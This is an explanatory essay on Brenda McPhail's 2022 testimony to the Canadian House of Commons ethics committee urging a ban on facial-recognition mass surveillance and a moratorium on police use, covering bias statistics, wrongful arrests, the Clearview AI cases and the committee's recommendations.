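# Brenda McPhail's 2022 testimony on facial recognition and the call for a moratorium in Canada

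## The parliamentary study and McPhail's appearance

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares images of faces to confirm or find out who someone is. On 24 March 2022, Brenda McPhail, who then directed the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's (CCLA) work on privacy, technology and surveillance, testified about FRT to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) of Canada's House of Commons. According to the official transcript, ETHI's *Evidence* (2022), she asked for a ban on FRT for mass surveillance and a moratorium on more targeted uses, particularly by police, until Canada has an adequate law. That October, ETHI's report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recommended a federal moratorium, with exceptions, on the use of FRT by federal police and industry, and legislation to prohibit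 mass surveillance.

McPhail spoke for the CCLA, an independent non-profit founded in 1964, and not as a private expert. *Brenda McPhail*, a profile published by the Centre for Free Expression at Toronto Metropolitan University, confirms the CCLA post and a doctorate from the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information. McPhail later helped run a master's program in digital policy at McMaster University and is now senior technology and policy advisor to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner.

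### How facial recognition works

Angelina Wang, a graduate researcher in computer science at Princeton University, explained to ETHI how developers build these systems. Developers give a machine-learning model a large set of face images, labelled to show where the face is in each image and which images show the same person. The model learns from those examples instead of following hand-written rules such as "two people with the same eye colour are more likely to be the same person". The sets range from 10,000 images to millions. Developers collect the images through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or scrape them (copy them in bulk) from websites such as Flickr.

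The trained model converts a face image into a list of numbers. Lists from two pictures of the same person should be closer together than lists from pictures of different people. To compare two images, the system measures the distance between their lists and reports it as a similarity score.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives, in which the system matches images of two different people. Raising it produces more misses, in which the system fails to match two images of the same person. No threshold eliminates both errors, because two pictures of one man, taken ten years apart in different light, can score lower than pictures of two men who look alike. Rob Jenkins, a psychologist at the University of York in England, told the committee that age, angle, lighting and expression all change a person's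 appearance, and that systems have difficulty overcoming this.

Systems use these scores in two ways. One-to-one matching, or verification, checks a face against the stored image of one claimed person, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching, or identification, searches a database of many faces for the best match to an unknown person. Colin Stairs, chief information officer of the Toronto Police Service, described a common police version in which officers take a still from a camera that recorded a crime scene and compare it with a database of mug shots, which are photographs of people police have arrested and processed.

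The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A phone makes one comparison each time a stranger picks it up, so it will almost never open for the wrong person. A search through 500,000 mug shots at the same threshold will return about five wrong people on average, whether or not the person police are looking for is in the database. Police systems therefore commonly produce a ranked list of candidates for a human to review.

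People sometimes use the term for a third kind of software. Diane Poitras, president of Quebec's privacy regulator, pointed to systems in shopping centres that estimate visitors' age or sex without trying to identify them.

### The study and the force of its report

ETHI members voted unanimously for the study on 13 December 2021. The federal Privacy Commissioner had already investigated Clearview AI, a company that scraped billions of faces from the internet, and its use by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force. Greg Fergus, a Liberal member, said the subject had already been pending for three years.

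The committee held nine public meetings between 21 March and 16 June 2022 and received eight briefs. It counted 33 witnesses, but its report lists 31 people, because Stairs and the RCMP's André Boileau each appeared twice. The witnesses were reasonably varied and included civil liberties groups, academics, the RCMP, the Toronto police and their oversight board, and three privacy commissioners. Industry was less well represented, and Owen Larter of Microsoft was the only witness from a major vendor of the technology. Facebook and Google declined invitations, Amazon accepted but could not appear after a schedule change, and nobody from Clearview AI is listed.

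Pat Kelly, the Conservative chair, tabled the report in the House on 4 October 2022. It contains 19 recommendations. According to the committee's news release, *Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics publishes report* (2022), members of all four parties on the committee (the governing Liberals, the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democrats) supported them. On his own website, in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee*, Kelly describes the recommendations as "agreed to by all four parties". The news release's wording is more careful, because Liberal members of a committee can endorse a moratorium without committing a Liberal cabinet to one.

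The committee also cannot make cabinet act. Under the House of Commons' official guide, *Committees*, a committee presents its findings and recommendations to the House and may ask the government to respond within 120 days. ETHI asked for a response, which was due at the start of February 2023. The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023) let ministers answer the recommendations one by one, answer them in groups, or send the chair a general letter. A government that misses the deadline risks a charge of contempt of Parliament, though the duty to respond ends if Parliament is dissolved for an election. A government that responds on time can reject every recommendation without facing that penalty. Norman Doyle, a Conservative who chaired another committee, said of committee recommendations that the government "clearly doesn't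 have to act on any of them" (openparliament.ca, 2006).

The government did reply, and ETHI published the *Government Response to the Sixth Report of the Standing Committee*. Daniel Therrien, who as Privacy Commissioner oversaw Canada's two main federal privacy laws, told the committee that only legislation could impose a moratorium and that the commissioner had no power to do so.

### The hearing of 24 March 2022

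McPhail appeared at the second of the nine meetings, on a panel of four. Kelly had put all the witnesses together to save time, and gave each five minutes for an opening statement.

McPhail began by telling members that they would hear some witnesses promote the benefits of FRT and others warn of dire consequences, and she conceded that "Both sides of the debate are valid." The rest of her statement depends on this concession. She asked for a ban only on mass surveillance, rather than on every use, and later spoke of putting guardrails around "potentially beneficial uses".

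McPhail said the CCLA looks at FRT "through a rights lens", meaning that privacy is only one of the rights at stake. The others she named were equality, freedom of association and assembly, freedom of expression, protection from unreasonable search and seizure, the presumption of innocence, and liberty and security of the person. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution, and other laws protect these rights. She argued that the presumption of innocence is at stake because a system able to search everyone's face places everyone in a permanent police lineup, including people whom no officer has any reason to suspect. On equality, members had already heard that FRT makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, and McPhail warned that a more accurate system might be more dangerous to those same groups.

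McPhail compared two uses of one-to-one matching to show why privacy protections alone are not enough. Many people unlock their phones with their faces, which is convenient and, with proper safeguards, may carry relatively little privacy risk. The Liberal Party of Canada had used a similar tool in voting to nominate its candidates before the 2021 federal election. McPhail said both had technical privacy protections, but the second was much riskier because it was part of "grassroots democracy". She did not explain how the harm would occur. One possibility is that a party member whom the tool fails to recognize may lose a vote, whereas a phone's owner can type a passcode instead. If the tool fails more often for some groups than for others, those groups lose more votes. A regulator who checked only how each system stores and secures its images could miss this difference.

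McPhail cautioned members against letting familiarity "breed a sense of inevitability", then said she hoped that the study would examine "whether—not just when and how" Canadians should use FRT. The CCLA's published text, *Oral Submission to the Standing Committee* (McPhail, 2022), has "IF" in capitals at this point. The emphasis matters because people who study how to regulate a technology have already assumed that it will stay.

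McPhail called for an outright ban on mass surveillance, meaning the scanning of people indiscriminately and without suspicion. She wanted targeted uses, such as identifying one suspect from a crime-scene image, to stop until Parliament passes a comprehensive law, which might then permit some of them. She also wanted a single data protection law for government and business, since both buy the same technology but answer to different rules. She would have preferred a law written specifically for biometrics (measurements of the body that identify a person) or for algorithmic technologies that depend on large amounts of data.

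The other three witnesses also wanted regulation, though they disagreed about how much FRT to allow in the meantime. Alex LaPlante of Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's artificial intelligence lab, spoke in a personal capacity and was the most optimistic. She saw "a lot of value" in FRT and wanted rules proportionate to risk, with consent for collecting biometric data, limits on reusing it for new purposes, impact assessments, and testing for as long as a system is in use. She argued that banks already govern high-risk AI this way. But she said many FRT products on the market are black boxes that outsiders cannot validate or audit, which makes that approach hard to apply to them as they stand.

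Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 Canadian organizations, took the position closest to McPhail's but went further in one respect. He asked the federal government to ban FRT surveillance immediately and then consult the public on regulating the technology in general. The coalition also wanted stronger enforcement powers for the Privacy Commissioner and reform of both federal privacy laws.

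Françoys Labonté, head of the Computer Research Institute of Montréal, made the only direct challenge to McPhail's framing of the subject. Labonté said that FRT in itself neither requires nor involves personal information, because it only establishes whether a new image matches one already in the system. Labonté also noted that most Canadians' faces are already online with their names attached, and asked whether a shopping centre that aims advertisements at passing faces is so different from a website that does the same with cookies. McPhail replied during questions that a face is among the most sensitive kinds of personal information, and that Canadian privacy law treats it as personally identifiable. McPhail's answer is stronger on the legal point, because Labonté was describing only the matching step, while the law also covers the images that go into it. The two disagreed less than it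 sounded, since Labonté also called for clear rules and informed consent, and expected most Canadians to support a ban on "Big Brother" tracking through public cameras.

The questioning was uneven, partly because Zoom kept failing. The connection dropped just after Fergus asked McPhail whether it would be better to ban all FRT until a legal framework existed, and Kelly suspended the meeting. After a second attempt at the question, McPhail answered "I do" and described the CCLA's moratorium as similar to a ban "until we sort this out". A few minutes later the sound failed and the meeting stopped again.

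Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois questioned only Labonté, mostly about data collection and consent. Liberal, Conservative and New Democratic members pressed the witnesses on police and security agencies. Parm Bains, a Liberal from British Columbia, asked whether the Vancouver police had a policy on FRT. McPhail did not know, but said Toronto had recently adopted what the CCLA believed was the first such policy in Canada, and that other forces were reportedly waiting to see it. She added that getting information from police forces through access requests was "like pulling teeth". Matthew Green, a New Democrat, asked whether a false positive had ever harmed an innocent person. James Bezan, a Conservative, asked whether scraping photographs of protesters from social media would violate their civil liberties, and McPhail said she believed it would.

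Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal, asked the hardest questions about the moratorium itself. She wanted to know exactly whom it would bind and how it could work when the technology was already so widespread. Nobody on the panel opposed a moratorium outright. Its opponents, including Stairs, Larter and, in part, Therrien, testified at later meetings, so McPhail never had to answer them in person.

Kelly finished the second round of questions shortly after five o'clock. Half an hour remained on the schedule, but he expected the bells calling members to a vote in about 15 minutes. Damien Kurek, a Conservative, then used his turn to move a motion on conflicts of interest in pandemic spending. Fergus said he was "dumbfounded". Iqra Khalid, another Liberal, objected that the committee had defeated almost the same motion on 13 December, and challenged Kelly's ruling that it was in order. The committee upheld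 the ruling by six votes to five. Debate continued until the bells rang, members refused the unanimous consent needed to continue, and the meeting ended without another question about FRT.

Khalid had apologized to the witnesses for the lost time and invited them to send anything further in writing. ETHI's report lists a brief from McSorley's coalition but none from the CCLA.

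## Accuracy and bias in police mug-shot searches

Canadian police defended the mug-shot search more firmly than any other targeted use of FRT. McPhail told the committee that even this use was "not necessarily uncontroversial", because the databases have long-known problems of bias and nobody had thought the practice through (ETHI, *Evidence, Number 012*, 2022).

### How Toronto police run a search

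The Toronto Police Service said that a technician in its forensic identification service runs the probe photo, the image of the unknown person, against Intellibook, the force's mug-shot database, and examines the results. Stairs called the force's threshold a "hurdle rate". A result above it is not an identification, and officers have to corroborate it by other methods. Stairs said the force uses the technology only in major cases.

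According to ETHI's report, the force takes the photographs in Intellibook under the federal Identification of Criminals Act. Stairs said body-camera images do not go into Intellibook. In February 2022 the force's civilian oversight board adopted a policy that classes FRT as "high risk", which requires a review before adoption, human involvement in every use, and at least two years of follow-up. Dubi Kanengisser, a senior advisor to the board, said it would be unacceptable for police to arrest someone because of a software error that no human had checked.

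These safeguards are sensible but limited. Stairs presented the hurdle rate as a response to bias in photographic systems, which favour lighter faces. If the software gives higher similarity scores to photos of two different people from one group than from another, the same hurdle will produce more false matches for the first group. Raising the hurdle for everyone may not close that gap.

The technician is a weaker check than most people would expect. Jenkins, the York psychologist, told members that humans are very good at recognizing people they know but "surprisingly bad" at matching strangers, even after years of professional practice. In ETHI's *Evidence, Number 015* (2022), he said that experienced passport staff make errors about 10% of the time when they compare a live face with a photo. A police technician may have a harder task, because the software has already picked out the faces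 most similar to the suspect's and the probe photo may be poor. If a technician wrongly accepted one lookalike in ten, a list of ten lookalikes would produce one wrong suspect on average. Jenkins nonetheless favoured human review, because people notice absurd errors that computers make, such as those caused by a pair of glasses.

Much therefore depends on whether there is corroborating evidence independent of the search. Phone records or a receipt can show that a suspect was somewhere else. A witness who picks the same man from a set of photographs provides much weaker evidence, because the software selected him for his resemblance to the person the witness saw.

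### What the committee heard about error rates

McPhail began her argument about bias by saying that faulty systems work less well on the faces of people who are Black, brown, Indigenous, Asian, female or young.

The best evidence for this is a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government body that tests facial recognition algorithms. The study compared false positive rates across demographic groups. Algorithms from U.S. developers had higher rates for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. On American law enforcement images, the rates were highest for Indigenous people. Rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly. LaPlante told the committee that for some algorithms the rates differed by factors of 10 or even 100, while the best systems were 99.9% accurate and performed consistently across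 groups.

A tenfold difference in false match rates matters a great deal in a large database. Suppose software wrongly matches two strangers from one group once in every million comparisons, and two strangers from another group ten times as often. Police search for a suspect from each group, comparing each suspect with 200,000 mug shots of people from the same group. A search like the first would produce a false match about once in every five attempts. A search like the second would produce two false matches on average, or 20 if the second group's rate were 100 times the first group's. Whether Toronto's residents face anything like this depends on the software the police use. Stairs said the force chose its software with the aim of minimizing racial bias, but the committee's report gives no error rates for it.

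Ana Brandusescu, an expert on AI governance, cited a study by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The report places these figures under the heading of misidentification. But *Gender Shades*, their study, tested software that predicts whether a face is male or female, as Wang explained to members in the April hearing. An error for a woman meant that the software labelled her as a man, not that it confused her with another woman, so the 34.7% figure does not directly measure how often a mug-shot search picks out the wrong person.

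The same confusion came up more than once in the committee's hearings. Cynthia Khoo, a researcher with the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, had told the committee that FRT misidentifies more than one in three darker-skinned women. Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, later put a similar figure to Wang as an error rate for facial recognition, although she had explained in the same meeting that the study was about gender. Wang still thought the study important because it showed how a high overall accuracy can hide very different results for different groups. That is a fair use of the study, but the NIST results are much more relevant to police searches.

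Witnesses mostly blamed the training data. Jenkins said an algorithm trained mainly on white faces will be better at recognizing white faces, and that this gap can be explained without assuming programmers are prejudiced. Wang added that models from Asia have different biases. Developers can collect more varied images and report accuracy separately for each group, but Wang warned that collecting those images can violate the privacy of the people the change is meant to help. Better training data also cannot fully make up for a bad photograph. According to LaPlante, NIST found that algorithms do well on mug shots, partly because police often take them in a way that allows for different skin tones. But each search compares mug shots with another image, such as a still from a street camera, that was not taken this way.

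Nestor Maslej, a research associate at Stanford University, reported that in 2017 some of the leading algorithms had error rates of roughly 20% to 50% on certain NIST datasets. By 2021 none had an error rate above 3%, and the best was at 0.1%. This improvement weakens any case for a moratorium that relies on the technology not working. It does not show that the gap in error rates between groups has closed, because the overall rate can fall while one group's rate remains ten times another's. Jenkins also cautioned that vendors often report results from ideal conditions, and that researchers know little about how most systems perform in realistic ones.

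A small error rate can still affect many people. Jenkins gave the example of Heathrow Airport in London, with around 100,000 passengers a day, and said that 99% accuracy would mean 100 misidentifications daily. The correct figure is 1,000. An error rate of 0.1%, the best that Maslej reported, would produce 100.

### Why better accuracy might be more dangerous

McPhail then argued that if developers fix the technology so that it works on all faces, it "may become even more dangerous". Police already focus disproportionately on the groups that faulty systems misidentify. She said that identifying people in those groups perfectly could produce "simply more perfectly targeted discriminatory actions".

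One objection to counting greater accuracy as a loss is that if a system's false positives fall mostly on Black people, they have the most to gain from reducing those errors. Fewer false positives should mean fewer innocent people arrested. Accurate searches also help victims, who may belong to the same groups as the people misidentified.

The objection answers the concern about harm from errors, at least for any single search. It is weaker when applied to all searches together, because police who trust a tool are likely to use it more. If the error rate falls tenfold but officers run ten times as many searches, the number of false matches stays the same.

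Correct matches can also cause harm. Few people would call it discriminatory when police identify the right person in a shooting. But suppose officers search for people who committed minor offences, mainly in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Even if every match were correct, residents there would face charges for conduct that police overlook elsewhere, and better software would make this easier. How far McPhail's warning applies therefore depends on which offences police search for, and Toronto partly addresses it by limiting searches to major cases.

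The composition of the database causes a further problem that better software cannot remove. In a hypothetical city of one million people, police have photographed 5% of one group and 20% of another. The software is equally accurate for both groups, with a one in 100,000 chance of a false match for each stored photo, and police run 1,000 searches.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
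| Residents | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| People in the mug-shot database | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| False matches in 1,000 searches | 450 | 200 |
| False matches per resident | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |

A member of the smaller group is four times as likely to be the subject of a false match, even though the software treats every photo alike. If a vendor eliminated false matches, the database would still skew the correct ones. If people in both groups were equally likely to commit a crime, and past arrests gave no indication of who had, a search could find 20% of offenders in the smaller group but only 5% in the larger. Past arrests do give some indication, which is why police search mug shots. But a mug shot records an arrest, not a conviction, and arrests also reflect where officers patrol and whom they stop. New arrests then add more photographs to the database.

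Stairs described the search as "very similar to witnesses giving testimony" and not a significant change. The comparison holds for one suspect whom a witness knows, but the software compares a stranger with everyone the police have ever photographed, which a witness cannot do.

Other witnesses shared McPhail's view. Khoo said that a perfect system might still harm historically oppressed groups, and Wang said that nobody can separate the technology from how police use it. Jenkins said that low accuracy risks miscarriages of justice, unequal accuracy threatens equality, and high accuracy for everyone threatens privacy. McPhail went further than Jenkins, since she thought equality remained at risk even when accuracy was high and equal. The mug-shot example supports her. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) treats the technology as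 too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*. McPhail did not say that, and her moratorium leaves room for a law that controls the purpose of a search and the contents of the database.

### Wrongful arrests

When Green asked about innocent people harmed by false positives, McPhail described how American police went to the home of Robert Williams, a Black man whom the software had misidentified, and handcuffed him in front of his young children. At the time, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was litigating on behalf of several misidentified men, all of them Black. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would not arrest people on facial recognition results alone. Khoo named two other misidentified men, Nijeer Parks and Michael Oliver, and spoke of lost jobs, broken relationships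 and traumatized children.

The number of known cases in the United States has since grown to 15 by the ACLU's count, according to Global News in *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error*. CBS News also refers to more than a dozen such arrests in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The ACLU's count is probably too low, because a defendant may never learn that a search led police to them. Nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful arrests without knowing how many searches American police have run.

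Recent cases show how police can fail to corroborate a facial recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. As ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he alleges in his complaint that the department's policy treated a match only as a lead and that the detective failed to verify his identity. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit and held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge did not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

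A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail makes a similar allegation against police in North Dakota. Her complaint says they treated a match as probable cause, the grounds American police need for an arrest, without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*). McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) attributes wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to the same mistake. The rule that Osorio says the Florence detective ignored is essentially the one Stairs described in Toronto. A written rule is not enough unless someone checks that officers follow it, which is why McPhail wanted the law itself to provide for independent oversight and enforcement.

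McPhail said that she did not know of any false positive in Canada that had caused "material harm" to an innocent person. She said this was partly because police forces had been "cautious and measured" and had made relatively limited use of the technology. The committee's report narrowed her answer, stating that she knew of no misidentification that had led to criminal charges. Material harm is much broader and could include a wrongful detention, a search of someone's home, or a job lost during an investigation that ended without charges. Gordon Sage of the RCMP gave a similarly narrow assurance that the force's use of FRT had never resulted in a prosecution in Canada.

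Neither statement proves that no one had been harmed. McPhail had struggled to get information from police forces, and people who are questioned and released have little reason to suspect that facial recognition was involved.

### The committee's response on bias

Three of the committee's recommendations deal with bias directly. In Recommendation 8, it asked the government to invest more in studying how AI affects different demographic groups and in teaching Canadians about digital technology and their privacy rights. In Recommendation 9, it called for full disclosure of racial, age or other biases in any FRT the government uses, as soon as testing or live use reveals them, subject to national security. In Recommendation 13, it asked the government to update the Canadian Human Rights Act to cover discrimination caused by FRT and other AI.

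Recommendation 9 is weaker than it looks because it doesn't require testing. An agency that never measures error rates by group will have no known bias to disclose. Larter, speaking for Microsoft, had gone further. He wanted vendors to open their systems to independent testing and be required to fix any material gaps in performance.

Recommendation 13 comes closer to McPhail's concern, since a human rights complaint can be about how an agency uses an accurate system, not just about the system's mistakes. But the act covers federal bodies such as the RCMP, while the Toronto police are subject to Ontario's human rights law. None of the three recommendations would change whose photographs are in a mug-shot database.

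## Mass surveillance and private-sector uses

McPhail illustrated the danger of mass surveillance with a database built by Clearview AI, an American company. It can include anyone whose face appears on a public website, whereas a mug-shot database includes only people the police have arrested. She was also concerned about uses outside policing, and brought up cameras in shopping malls and a political party's voting tool.

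### Clearview AI and the "perpetual police lineup"

According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Clearview's software scans sites such as YouTube, Instagram and Facebook and copies the faces it finds, along with each page's title, description and link. It converts each face into a list of numbers, which the company keeps indefinitely with the picture and the link. When a client uploads a photo of an unknown person, the software returns pictures with matching numbers and links to the pages they came from. The client can then search those pages for a name, an employer or friends.

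Clearview AI's database held about three billion images when the RCMP was using it, and an Australian tribunal put the number at 30 billion in 2023. Someone who has never used social media can be in the database because a friend posted wedding pictures that show them.

McPhail called this a "perpetual police lineup". In an ordinary lineup, police place one suspect among a few people they do not suspect. A Clearview search compares the unknown face with everyone in the database, without their knowledge. The Charter guarantees the presumption of innocence to people charged with an offence, and being in a database is not a charge. McPhail was relying on the broader idea that police should have a reason to suspect people before investigating them.

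In February 2021 the privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec found that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. The federal commissioner found that it had collected images on a mass scale, without consent and for inappropriate purposes. Clearview argued that the photos were publicly available, but the exemptions for public information are narrow, and British Columbia's refers to publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. The commissioners told Clearview to stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada, and delete those it had. The company had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it called the other two demands unjustified and impossible to meet.

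That June, the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, the law on how federal institutions handle personal information, by collecting information that Clearview had obtained illegally. The RCMP had bought two licences in October 2019. Sage told the committee he believed that an investigator at the force's child exploitation centre had obtained the first licence without the director general's knowledge. No policy prevented this, and nobody checked whether the software complied with the Charter.

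Sage said the RCMP used Clearview in only three investigations, two to identify victims and one to track a fugitive abroad. In one case, Clearview helped officers find a sexually exploited child after other methods had failed for nine or ten years. Anyone proposing a ban has to address that serious benefit. But the commissioner's office linked only 6% of the RCMP's searches to identifying victims, and the force did not account for about 85%. Sage said those were tests that members ran on photos of themselves or celebrities. Even if he was right, officers were experimenting with a database of illegally collected faces before anyone had approved it.

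The RCMP accepted Commissioner Therrien's recommendations but not all of his findings. Section 4 of the Privacy Act allows an institution to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of the institution's programs or activities. The RCMP argued that the section does not explicitly require an institution to verify that its supplier acted lawfully. Therrien agreed that the duty was not explicit but said the section implied it, since otherwise a federal institution could hire a company to do what it may not do itself.

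Therrien's interpretation makes more sense of the act, though the RCMP had a fair point about the wording. In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the government to amend section 4 to require institutions to ensure that any third party supplying personal information follows lawful practices. The amendment would settle the dispute for future purchases.

### Clearview's court challenges

In December 2021 the three provincial commissioners issued binding orders against Clearview, which the federal commissioner had no power to do. British Columbia's order banned the service in the province and required Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' faces and to delete those it had already collected. Clearview had agreed to similar measures for Illinois residents after a lawsuit there. It told the B.C. commissioner that it could not do the same for British Columbians, but did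 not say why.

Clearview challenged all three orders. McPhail told members that the company was claiming, among other things, a free expression right to data scraped from the internet.

Clearview has lost twice in British Columbia, in December 2024 and on appeal in February 2026. It argued that the province could not regulate an American company that no longer did business there. The three appeal judges disagreed, because Clearview had marketed its service in the province until July 2020 and had continued to collect facial images of people there. They also found it reasonable for the commissioner to conclude that the photos were not "publicly available" under the statute and that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose. Clearview applied in April 2026 for permission to appeal further, and the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for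 British Columbia* (2026) listed no decision as of June.

The free expression argument was more successful in Alberta. In 2025 the Court of King's Bench accepted that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview, but found the law's exception for publicly available information too narrow to be consistent with freedom of expression. One reason was that the consent rule would also apply to ordinary search engines. When the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* compared the cases, the Quebec courts had not yet decided Clearview's challenge. They had only granted part of the company's request for confidentiality, in March 2025.

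The Alberta ruling is relevant to Recommendation 17, in which ETHI asked Parliament to prohibit capturing images of Canadians from the internet or public spaces to fill FRT databases or "artificial intelligence algorithms". A ban on building face databases would not affect search engines, but the phrase about algorithms is much broader and might prevent a developer from training any image software on public photographs. Enforcement would also be difficult, since Clearview collects faces regardless of where people are and a photo seldom shows whether someone is Canadian.

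### Cameras in shopping malls

When Kurek asked about other companies like Clearview, McPhail cited Cadillac Fairview, a mall owner. The company had put cameras in the directory screens that shoppers use to find stores, and software analysed the faces of people who looked at the screens. In October 2020 the federal, Alberta and B.C. commissioners found that it had collected sensitive biometric information without valid consent. McPhail said the company and its lawyers had privately decided this was appropriate, and that the practice came to light only because of a glitch.

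She added that almost every private vendor of facial recognition technology has a "similar model" to Clearview's. If she meant scraping, this is an exaggeration, because Cadillac Fairview used its own cameras on its own property. But both companies sought commercial value from people's faces without their knowledge or consent.

Labonté's comparison with online cookies is a reasonable challenge to McPhail, since most people put up with cookies. One answer is that people can delete cookies but cannot change their faces. They can also check which cookies a site has stored, whereas Cadillac Fairview's customers could not check what the directories recorded. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU also raised concerns about American stores such as Walgreens that estimate customers' age and gender to choose which advertisements to show them. She said this could steer people toward products according to gender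 stereotypes, which can happen even if the store never learns anyone's name.

Labonté's claim that FRT involves no personal information was clearly wrong about Clearview, which did not dispute in British Columbia that its facial data is personal information. The mall cameras are a harder case because the software turned faces into numbers and the company did not keep the original images. Still, the commissioners saw a "serious possibility" of identifying someone by combining the numbers with other data, such as the time and location.

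A later lawsuit gave some support to Labonté's view. A shopper tried to bring a class action against Cadillac Fairview, but the B.C. Supreme Court refused to let it proceed in 2025 (Bennett Jones, *Courts Continue Close Scrutiny of Privacy Class Actions*, 2026). The judge preferred the evidence of the company's expert, who said nobody could use the numbers to identify specific people or reconstruct their faces. Mach (2026) reported in *BCCA* in August that the province's Court of Appeal had upheld the refusal.

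But the case does not show that the commissioners were wrong. The judge could use their report only as background, and neither of the shopper's experts had properly examined the software. The court was also deciding whether a class action could proceed, not whether the company had broken privacy law. One problem was that shoppers could not tell whether they belonged to the class. Secret collection that leaves no pictures is very hard to challenge in court, which is a good reason to require consent beforehand.

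In Recommendation 15, the committee called for a rule requiring private companies to get opt-in consent before collecting any biometric information and barring them from making goods or services conditional on providing it. Cadillac Fairview would have had to ask shoppers first if the law counted its facial measurements as biometric information. A company could use the same expert evidence to argue that such measurements do not count. Parliament would therefore need to define biometric information to include facial measurements even when they do not identify anyone.

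### Unlocking a phone and voting for a candidate

Unlike the people in the other examples, voters in the Liberal Party's nomination knew they were using facial recognition. McPhail contrasted the vote with unlocking a phone to show that the same one-to-one matching carries more risk when a vote depends on it.

McPhail called the technology "potentially faulty and discriminatory" but gave no evidence that the party's tool had turned anyone away. Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a Princeton University researcher, provided better evidence for McPhail's argument. She had studied workers, such as Uber and Amazon drivers, whose employers use facial verification. Some who could not log in waited hours or days for a person to correct the error. Others told her they had to get out of their cars in dark parking lots and crouch in front of the headlights so the system could recognize them.

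These workers did not choose the tool and had no other way to start work. A voter facing a deadline could be in a similar position. Offering an alternative, such as having a person check identity documents, would remove much of the risk in both cases, even if the software became no more accurate.

None of ETHI's 19 recommendations mentions political parties, although the committee discussed McPhail's example in its report. The two main federal privacy laws generally do not cover federal parties. Recommendation 15 would not clearly cover them either, because a nomination vote is neither a good nor a service and a party is not an ordinary private company.

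### Charter rights and the case for a ban

McPhail warned that tools allowing "ubiquitous identification" would affect a full range of rights, but she did not explain how they would harm each one. Other witnesses gave some of the reasoning.

Freedom of expression and freedom of assembly depend partly on anonymity. People at a protest are visible, but most of those around them do not know their names. Khoo said FRT in public places would probably discourage people from protesting against injustice. If police could turn one photograph of a crowd into a list of names, people worried about their jobs or immigration status might stay home, even if police never used the list. Freedom of association is similarly at risk, because repeated matches at the door of a union office or a mosque would show who belongs to the group.

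The right against unreasonable search depends on whether people can reasonably expect privacy. Briefs to the committee pointed out that the Supreme Court has recognized a right to privacy even in public places, though police can argue that nobody expects privacy for a face on a public street. In 2024 the court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. An IP address can link anonymous online activity to a particular person, and a face match can similarly identify someone walking down the street. This suggests that police might need a warrant for some facial recognition searches, though the court was not ruling on that technology.

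Liberty is at stake when police detain someone because of a false match. Khoo warned that the technology would also make it easier to stalk women, which would threaten their security of the person. McPhail's concern about equality applies here as well.

The Charter protects people from governments, not companies, so it did not directly bind Clearview or Cadillac Fairview. It also allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them. McPhail's list therefore does not by itself show that mass surveillance should be illegal.

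The best argument for a ban is that the usual safeguards cannot work. Before issuing a warrant, a judge considers the grounds for suspecting a particular person or searching a particular place. When police scan everyone who enters a stadium, they scan nearly all of them without any grounds for suspicion. Consent does not work either, because people cannot realistically refuse to be scanned in places they need to go.

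But a complete ban would forbid police from scanning the same stadium for an abducted child, even if they immediately deleted every face that did not match. Such a scan might save the child, and most people would lose little. McPhail did not discuss such a case. A supporter of the ban could reply that police could load the faces of protest organizers into the same cameras the following week. People in the crowd would have to trust the police, because they would not notice any difference.

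In Recommendation 11, which comes closest to what McPhail wanted, the committee asked the government to define in law the acceptable uses of FRT and other algorithmic technologies and to prohibit all others, including mass surveillance. This is stricter than a list of forbidden uses because a new use would be illegal until Parliament approved it. However, the committee did not define mass surveillance, and its witnesses had disagreed about what the term means.

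### What police meant by mass surveillance

Police witnesses denied conducting mass surveillance. Paul Boudreau, an acting deputy commissioner of the RCMP, said the force did not use FRT for active surveillance or to capture mass protests. Stairs said that Toronto police do not make a practice of photographing protesters and use FRT to investigate crimes, not to watch people. Kanengisser said the city's police board would consider indiscriminate tracking unacceptable.

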